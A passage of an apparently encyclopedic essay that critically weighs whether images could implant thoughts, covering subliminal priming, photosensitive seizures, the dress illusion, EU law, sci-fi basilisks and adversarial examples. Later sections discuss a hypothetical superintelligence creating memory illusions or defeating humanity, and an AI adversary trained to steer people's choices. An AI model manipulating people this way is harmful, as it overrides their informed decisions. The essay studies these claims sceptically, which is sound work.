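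Ruch and colleagues instead tried to teach participants new information subliminally. In one experiment, they subliminally showed participants faces paired with occupations. When participants saw the faces openly almost half an hour later, the hidden occupations influenced their guesses about how much each person earned. In a second experiment, the researchers subliminally paired foreign words with translations, and participants were later better at judging whether a translation was correct. The effect was not significantly weaker after 25 minutes than after 15. In a news report on the study, Shemanski (2017) presents this as the kind of durability an advertisement would need to influence a later purchase.

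This is the closest any subliminal experiment has come to planting a thought. The information was specific (this person is a manager) and new, and participants hadn't consciously read it. But influencing a guess falls well short of creating a belief. Participants had to estimate a stranger's income with nothing else to go on, and they could lean slightly towards a higher number without believing that the stranger was a manager. A participant who knew the person's real job would presumably ignore the influence, though the researchers didn't test that.

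A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* (2017), reports that the subliminal memories were much weaker than consciously formed ones. It also lists earlier experiments in which people became physically aroused by a subliminal image after researchers had repeatedly paired it with an electric shock, and the reports of learning from hidden symbols that Skora and colleagues later questioned.

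The main objection to the half-hour effect is that participants may have consciously glimpsed a few of the occupations. Ordinary memory could then explain a small average shift in their guesses, since people easily remember a glimpsed word for 25 minutes. The result needs replication by an independent laboratory, with many more awareness trials and a delay of at least a day.

### The Pokémon broadcast

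On 16 December 1997, an image sequence in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television undoubtedly affected many people at once. It showed an explosion as a full-screen flicker between red and blue. According to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, the colours alternated 12 times a second for 6 seconds. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* gives the same rate but a duration of 4 seconds, and lists the colours as red and cyan.

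The usual count of children affected is 685. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* says that all 685 had seizures, although other accounts use this as the number taken to hospital, some of whom had different symptoms. By a common estimate, the episode reached about 4.6 million households. Even with only one viewer in each, the hospital cases would be

$$\frac{685}{4{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.015\%$$

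of the audience, or about one viewer in 6,700.

That is roughly what one would expect from the number of susceptible people. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites a figure of one person in 4,000 with photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights, patterns or certain colour changes can trigger a seizure. A larger group, between 0.3% and 8% of the population, shows an abnormal brain response to flashing light in a clinical test, though many of them never have a seizure. Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, so a children's cartoon reached an unusually susceptible audience.

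The seizure was the first for 76% of those affected. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* summarises a 1998 study which concluded that healthy young people can have a hidden photosensitivity that a deep red flicker can reveal even when the light is quite dim.

In a photosensitive person, the visual cortex is too easily excited. Synchronised flashes activate many of its neurons together, and once enough are active, the abnormal activity can spread. The flicker needs a suitable rate, contrast and size on the screen to trigger a seizure, but what it depicts doesn't matter. A flashing red and blue test card would work as well as a red and blue explosion. This mechanism has little in common with a perturbation that makes an omelette look slightly more like a cat, and a seizure doesn't leave the viewer with a new belief.

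Far more than 685 children said they felt ill. In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew (2001) examined reports of about 12,000 children with symptoms such as headaches, dizziness and nausea. They accept that some viewers had genuine seizures but argue that most of the other symptoms don't fit photosensitive epilepsy. Many children reported these symptoms only after news of the incident had spread. They conclude that most cases were mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety and the expectation of becoming ill cause real symptoms to spread through a group.

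That conclusion is hard to test long afterwards, because a flickering screen can also give people headaches without causing a seizure. If the conclusion is right, the story about the cartoon affected many more children than the cartoon did. The story also conveyed an idea to children, that watching the programme made people ill.

### The dress that divided its viewers

Flicker affects a small minority, but a still image can split an audience into large groups who see different things. In February 2015, many people who looked at a photograph of a blue and black striped dress saw it as white and gold, while friends looking at the same screen saw blue and black.

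Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) surveyed 1,401 people for *Striking Individual Differences in Color Perception Uncovered by 'the Dress' Photograph*. Of these, 57% described the dress as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, 11% as blue and brown, and 2% as something else. The proportions depend on who answers and how the question is asked. In a BuzzFeed poll that offered two answers, most visitors chose white and gold.

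The leading explanation is that people make different assumptions about the light. The colour that reaches the eye depends on both the object and its illumination, and the visual system automatically compensates for the illumination. The photograph is overexposed and gives few clues about where the light comes from. People who assume bluish shadow discount the blue and see white and gold, while people who assume yellowish indoor light discount the yellow and see blue and black.

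*Illumination Assumptions Account for Individual Differences in the Perceptual Interpretation of a Profoundly Ambiguous Stimulus in the Color Domain* (Wallisch, 2017) tested part of this explanation with more than 13,000 people. People who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see it as white and gold. People who get up early were also more likely to see it that way, perhaps because they spend more of their waking hours in daylight. The second result is only a correlation, and many early risers saw blue and black.

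The dress photograph had a strong effect by the measures on which the perturbation experiments did badly. It affected a large share of viewers, even with unlimited viewing time, and many still saw white and gold after learning the dress's real colours. But the person who took the photograph hadn't intended the effect and couldn't have chosen which viewers would see which colours.

Later work suggests that designers can produce such an effect on purpose. Wallisch and Karlovich (2019) photographed pink rubber clogs with white socks under green light, so that the clogs looked grey and the socks green. Viewers who assumed that the socks were white tended to see the clogs as pink. The image relied on an assumption that many viewers already held, just as the subliminal drink experiments relied on thirst. With both the clogs and the dress, people disagree only about a colour that everyone can see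 and discuss. A photograph taken in better light can correct a viewer who wrongly believes that the dress is white.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a rule on subliminal techniques. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, if several further conditions are met:

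- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025. They explain that a practice breaks this rule only if it meets all the conditions, so using a subliminal technique isn't enough by itself. Significant harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include words or images shown too briefly to be noticed consciously, and images hidden inside other visual content. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act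 means.

A faint adversarial perturbation might count as an image hidden inside another, but one that nudged undecided shoppers towards a brand of soup would be unlikely to meet the harm condition. An advertiser who tried it on television could still break another law, the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which forbids subliminal techniques in commercials whether or not they cause harm.

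Neither rule is evidence that subliminal techniques work. Legislators can ban something because it would be wrong if it worked, or because they don't want to wait to find out whether it does. Britain, Australia and the American broadcasters acted against subliminal advertising because of Vicary's claim, before he had shown anybody his data, and he later said that the data were too few to mean anything. *A virtual social H‐bomb*, a history of the controversy, describes many of the reactions as wildly overblown.

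The rules on flashing images have a much firmer basis. After the Pokémon broadcast, guidelines first developed in Britain and Japan spread worldwide. They restrict flashes that come more than three times a second and fill more than a quarter of the screen. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that seizures from television broadcasts in Japan became less common after the rules took effect. But Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026), in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, warn that short videos, virtual-reality headsets and illuminated building fronts produce stimuli that were not foreseen when broadcasting codes were written.

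## Arguments that a thought-implanting image could exist

None of the experiments with pictures implanted a thought, and most of them didn't test for it. The case that an image could do it rests mainly on theory. The idea is older than the theory, since science-fiction writers had been using it for decades before anyone made an adversarial image.

### Basilisks in science fiction

In science fiction, a basilisk is an image or piece of information that harms anyone who takes it in. The name comes from the mythical creature that kills with a glance. The best-known example is in "BLIT", a 1988 short story by the British writer David Langford. A terrorist sprays a stencilled pattern on walls, and people who look at it die. He protects himself with goggles that distort his view of it. In a sequel, reprinted in Lightspeed, a teacher explains that the inventor of these images had wondered whether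 there were "problems that crash the human brain".

Langford told Liptak, in *Author Spotlight*, that the idea came from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter explains a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel with the story of a record that nobody can play, because its vibrations destroy the record player. Langford wondered whether some images might do the same to human vision. In Ansible's *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, he says he had also been reading about the failings of pattern-recognition software. So machines' mistakes were part of the idea 25 years before researchers found an effective way to cause them on purpose.

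The analogy fails as an argument about real brains. Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Writing out such a statement doesn't stop the rules from proving everything they proved before. Likewise, a brain might fail to make sense of a picture and otherwise work normally. Langford says that his ideas came together "in a blaze of implausibility", and he hopes that such images are impossible.

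A BLIT image also has the wrong effect, since it stops the brain instead of implanting a belief. Langford's SF Encyclopedia entry *Basilisks* lists an older invention that comes closer. In A. E. van Vogt's *The War Against the Rull* (1959, made from earlier magazine stories), aliens draw simple patterns that implant hypnotic commands in anyone who looks at them. The entry also describes Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006), in which vampires have seizures when they see lines crossing at right angles. Those seizures have a real counterpart in photosensitive epilepsy.

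Greg Egan, Ken MacLeod and Charles Stross all refer to Langford's images in their novels. MacLeod's heroine complains that people keep wasting resources on the idea because of the remote chance that anything imaginable can somehow be done. These novels have made the idea familiar but no more likely to be true, since all three writers took it from the same short story.

In online discussions of AI, "basilisk" often refers to an argument rather than an image. In 2010, a forum user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might punish anyone who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the forum, banned discussion of the idea there for five years. Roko's basilisk can only worry people who read the argument and follow its reasoning.

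### Who makes the claim about real people

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, also discuss whether a superintelligence could exploit unknown weaknesses in the mind. They ask whether it could create "memory illusions", which would make people reliably remember an instruction their boss never gave, or "reasoning illusions", which would reliably cause a mistake in reasoning. They answer "Maybe, maybe not. We don't know" and don't give a probability.

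They reason roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can now make optical illusions that nobody could have made fifty years ago, because they have learned how the visual cortex handles colour and motion.
2. Scientists understand memory and reasoning much less well than vision.
3. The less people understand something, the more an opponent who does understand it can surprise them.
4. So a superintelligence that understood memory and reasoning might be able to make illusions there too.

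The first step is good evidence that understanding a system reveals new ways to mislead it. But the new optical illusions still only affect how things look, and fifty years of vision research hasn't produced one that changes people's beliefs about something unrelated to the image, such as their boss. The third step is true but doesn't make any particular surprise more likely than another. Someone who doesn't know how memory works should take more seriously both the possibility of memory illusions and the possibility that memory has undiscovered safeguards.

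Yudkowsky and Soares support the third step with cases in which sceptics were wrong. Researchers recovered a phone's encryption key by filming the power light of a device connected to it. In 2008, sceptics doubted that even a superintelligence could quickly predict how proteins fold, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs later did so for almost all biological proteins. These cases are a fair warning against declaring something impossible because it sounds absurd, but both relied on a known relationship. A computer's power use varies slightly with the key it is processing. Proteins usually keep a similar shape after a mutation, and Yudkowsky cited this at the time as a sign that folding must follow regular patterns. Nobody has identified such a relationship between the pixels in a picture of a lake and a belief about a bank.

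The book does confidently forecast that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, which its authors describe as "a very easy call". But they set reasoning illusions aside before arguing for this and say their argument doesn't need them, so a reader who finds the forecast convincing has no extra reason to believe in the illusions. The authors also don't say that a memory illusion would be an image. A long conversation might produce one, and the interviews about the balloon ride already had a little success.

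Some people in online discussions go further and think a sufficiently powerful AI probably could take over a mind through the eyes. They point out that the eyes send the brain something like 8 million bits of information a second, that every mental state is a physical state of the brain, and that advertising already influences people. They conclude that some sequence of images should make the viewer's neurons carry out a new pattern of behaviour that its designer intended. This is less than complete control, and one proponent doubts that images could put the brain into every state that drugs can.

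The eyes can certainly take in enough information to specify a thought. The sentence "My bank will fail on Friday" is 216 bits of ordinary computer text, which the eyes could deliver in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But capacity only limits how much control is possible. The cable that carries a shop's card payments could also carry an instruction to open the safe, but the safe would stay shut unless its lock was built to respond to messages from the cable. Critics in the same discussions reply that a sight mostly influences behaviour after the brain has worked out what it shows, and "that is a snake" contains far less information than the picture did. They compare this to computer security, where designers try to keep a program's data separate from its instructions. Photosensitive seizures, which flickering light can trigger, show that the brain's separation isn't perfect, although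 the flicker doesn't deliver a message.

### From a biased choice to targeted control

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on both Google studies, argued in a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, that their results are a warning. He named targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He described losing two hours to scrolling through Twitter, which only rearranges existing posts. If an AI could generate video, sound and text live, and fit them to his brain using his online history, he thought he would be unable to resist becoming as addicted or outraged as its makers wanted, or buying whatever soda they chose.

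One commentator used adversarial images as a "motivating example". A small perturbation can make a network give whatever answer the attacker wants, so extraordinarily precise control of at least one kind of neural system is possible. Some of these perturbations also influence people. He concluded that the brain "may be susceptible to similar things" and that people should worry more about manipulative stimuli targeted at them, though this is a conjecture that he hedged several times.

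The argument is weakest in its use of the word "similar". Attackers can make a network give almost any label on its list with near certainty. At the perturbation size that Sohl-Dickstein showed his audience, people's choice between two pictures shifted by 2 or 3 percentage points, and only after they were asked a question that indicated what to look for. The experiment supports the claim that people share some of the network's sensitivity, but it gives much less support to the claim that they can be controlled in the same way, which is what would matter for manipulation.

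He also tried the test on his audience, and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the targeted picture than for the other. That 60 to 40 split is a far larger effect than the experiment found. But a show of hands is a poor test because people can see how others are voting. And if everyone in an audience of 50 guessed, a split at least that favourable to the targeted picture would happen about one time in ten.

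His fear doesn't depend much on the experiment. A feed of videos made for one person could be addictive or persuasive because of what the videos openly show, even if people were completely immune to faint perturbations. People could also be somewhat sensitive to perturbations without being helpless in front of such a feed. Testing personalised feeds would tell us more about how dangerous they are than this experiment does.

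### A theorem about rare mistakes

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), argues on mathematical grounds that any classifier that sometimes makes mistakes on noisy pictures must also have adversarial examples, because in a space with very many dimensions almost every noisy picture lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

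Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in a photograph, and the classifier gets a small fraction $\mu$ of the noisy versions wrong. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then guarantees that at least half of all the noisy versions lie within a distance

$$d = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of one that the classifier gets wrong. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which gives −2.33 for a $\mu$ of 1%. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, even though the total size of the noise grows with it.

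For pictures like those in Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiment, random noise with a total size of 30 has a $\sigma$ of about 0.077. If 1% of the noisy versions of a picture fooled a classifier, half of all the noisy versions would lie within 0.18 of one that fooled it, a distance less than a hundredth of the size of the noise. Ford and colleagues found that how often real image classifiers make mistakes on noisy images largely predicts how close their adversarial examples are.

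The theorem assumes a fixed rule, under which the same picture always gets the same answer, so people's mistakes on noisy photographs don't by themselves prove that everyone has adversarial examples very close by. If someone presses the wrong button once in a hundred trials because their attention wandered, no particular picture caused the mistake, and there is no set of bad pictures for other pictures to be near. Experimenters would have to show the same noisy picture many times to measure how far people's mistakes depend on the exact picture.

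Even for a viewer who followed a fixed rule, the theorem would apply only if some noisy versions caused the right kind of mistake. Those versions could be extremely rare. If one noisy version in $10^{100}$ planted the belief about the bank, half of the noisy versions would still lie within about 1.6 of one that did. But if none of them planted it, $\mu$ would be zero and the formula would give no finite distance. The theorem can show that a rare mistake is nearby, but it can't show that a given kind of mistake is possible at all, which is what is in dispute for thought implantation.

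### An aftereffect that can last for months

The McCollough effect, which the psychologist Celeste McCollough reported in 1965, is better evidence that a picture can leave a lasting mark. The viewer spends several minutes looking at two coloured gratings in turn, for example red and black vertical stripes and green and black horizontal ones. Afterwards, black and white vertical stripes look faintly green, and horizontal ones look faintly pink. Jones and Holding (1975) found that about fifteen minutes of viewing could produce an effect lasting around three months, as long as nobody tested the viewer in the meantime.

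This effect does well on several measures that the perturbation experiments failed. It works on most people with normal colour vision, the designer chooses which stripes will look which colour, and knowing about the effect doesn't make the tint disappear. It shows that a picture can change a brain for more than a few seconds.

The argument for thought implantation is that vision has regularities a designer can exploit, and the rest of the brain also consists of neurons that change with experience, so a designer might be able to leave marks on belief as lasting as the McCollough effect. The first two steps are correct. But the McCollough effect is possible because nearly everyone's visual system responds to colour and orientation in much the same way, and the stripes directly supply both. A picture can present "red" and "vertical" to almost any viewer, but it can't present "my bank is about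 to fail" without depicting it in some way, and there is no reason to think that two viewers' brains store that thought in the same pattern.

The effect also doesn't change beliefs. Someone who knows about the effect and sees a green tinge on a printed grating doesn't think the printer used green ink.

### From a wrong label to a belief

An attack succeeds if it makes "truck" the most probable label for a bear, because a classifier makes no other judgments that might conflict with that label.

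Someone who believes a bank will fail on Friday would also expect queues at the branches and reports in the news, and would probably move their savings. If asked why they believed it, they would look for a reason. If an image implanted only the belief that the bank will fail, that belief would clash with most of what the person already thought about the bank. The attack would have to change those thoughts too or stop the person from noticing the conflict, so making them agree with the sentence for a moment wouldn't be enough.

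People sometimes hold specific beliefs without adequate reasons and despite everything else they know. In the Capgras delusion, for example, a patient insists that an impostor has replaced a husband or wife. Such cases show that a human brain can hold an isolated belief, but they leave open whether an image can cause one. The delusion typically requires disease or injury, the same damage doesn't produce it in everyone, and no doctor knows how to choose its content.

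Even if such an image exists for some viewer, an attacker would still have to find it. As in the brain experiments, the search would need partial successes to guide it. The first images tried would probably not implant the belief in anyone, so checking for the belief alone wouldn't show which image came closest. The attacker would have to look for a weaker effect, such as slightly more worry about money.

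The strong claim also requires one image to plant the same belief in a large share of its viewers, so the image can't be tailored to any of them. It could only use something that most brains have in common, such as their response to coloured stripes. Sohl-Dickstein has a more plausible fear, which is of content made for his "particular brain" using his own history.

### Steering people with feedback

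In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program to steer people's choices over a long series of trials. Their experiment shows how much an adversary gains from watching its victim.

The researchers first recorded how people behaved in a simple task, then trained a neural network to stand in for a person by predicting each choice from the choices and rewards before it. They trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against the stand-in many times and rewarding it whenever the stand-in did what the researchers wanted. The adversary then played against real people. Like the attacks on vision, this method relied on transfer from a model to a human, but the model had learned directly from human behaviour.

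In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two options, each of which sometimes paid a reward. The adversary controlled when each option would pay, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. People still chose the adversary's target option about 70% of the time. With the usual correction for guessing, that means the adversary determined about 40% of the choices. It did this largely by putting the other option's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that option, so people usually didn't collect them.

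In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The adversary arranged the order of the symbols so that people made almost a quarter more errors. In the third, people invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to pay back. One version learned to maximize its own earnings, and another learned to make the two players' earnings more equal.

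The 70% is a large effect on healthy adults who had time to think. In the first task, the adversary arranged for the favoured option to pay better in each person's own experience. People who came to prefer it were responding sensibly to misleading evidence, as is someone who believes a forged photograph. So even this result isn't an implanted thought, though it might concern a regulator more than an implanted thought would.

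A single fixed image can't use this method, because its maker has to choose one picture for every viewer in advance, without learning how any of them responds. After ten choices between two options, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories, and the adversary can respond differently to each. It can adapt to whether a person is cautious or impatient, and correct its mistakes as it goes.

A stream of images would restore much of the advantage. A social media service that shows someone 500 pictures a day, and records how long they look at each, can choose the next picture based on the response to the last. Some people in discussions of AI risk argue that this kind of data, gathered from millions of users, would make it possible to find weaknesses in the mind. This route is more credible than a single picture. However, the service would measure attention and clicks, so it would get better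 at producing those. To plant a belief about a bank, it would need some sign of what each user believed about banks.

### What a lower bound can establish

People who take the strong claim seriously argue that weak experimental results set only a lower bound on how much an image can affect the mind. Researchers have tried a tiny share of all possible images, and they designed those with imperfect models of the brain. With better models, they might find much more effective images.

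In symbols, let $b(x)$ be the share of viewers in whom an image $x$ produces some effect, let $T$ be the images that anybody has tested, and let $X$ be all possible images. Then

$$\max_{x \in T} b(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} b(x)$$

and this is true whatever the experiments find. Testing an image on more people doesn't help with the right-hand side. If a picture planted a belief in none of 1,000 viewers, researchers could be 95% confident that it works on fewer than about 0.3% of people like them, but they would have learned this about one picture.

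Earlier results give this reply some support. Robust models altered most of people's category reports with image changes of the same size as those from random noise and standard models, whose weak effects had made the reports look stable. It would be a similar mistake to treat a 2-point bias as the limit of what a faint perturbation can do.

The reply can't establish how much higher the limit is, because the inequality holds even if the best image has already been found. It also holds for every other imaginable effect, such as an image that teaches its viewers to speak Finnish, so it isn't a reason to expect any particular one. To show that thought implantation is more likely, its proponents would need evidence specific to beliefs.

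The bound also applies only to the effect that the researchers measured. The robust models raised the lower bound on changed category reports, but their pictures visibly came to resemble the new animal. The lower bound on planting a belief that the picture doesn't depict is still zero. Researchers could test for such a belief in a series of experiments with steadily better models. A small but repeatable effect that grew with the quality of the model would make the strong claim much more plausible, while the claim would become steadily less plausible if category reports kept shifting further and beliefs never changed.

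### "Hacked" brains and watermarks

Some news reports have made the experiments sound closer to mind control than they were. MIT Technology Review's *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* (2018) appeared shortly after Elsayed and colleagues released their study. The article leaves out that viewers saw the images for only a fraction of a second, although the phrase "Time-Limited Humans" is in the study's title. Its illustration is a cat altered to look like a dog. This appears to be the borderline picture from the paper, which the researchers didn't use in the experiment.

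"Hacked" also suggests that an intruder has taken control of a system and can make it do other things. In the experiment, people in a hurry pressed the wrong one of two buttons somewhat more often.

The Decoder made a different mistake when it reported DeepMind's follow-up study. *Human perception can be subtly influenced by watermarked AI images* opens by saying that watermarked images can make people think of cats without knowing why. Veerabadran and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations, not watermarks. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognise where an image came from, and its designer has no reason to make it look like a cat to people or to software.

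A caption in the same article says that people "reliably selected the manipulated image". In fact, the researchers had manipulated both images in each pair, and the reliable above-chance result was an average across hundreds of people. The Decoder acknowledges at the end that SynthID, DeepMind's watermarking system, may work differently from the perturbations in the study.
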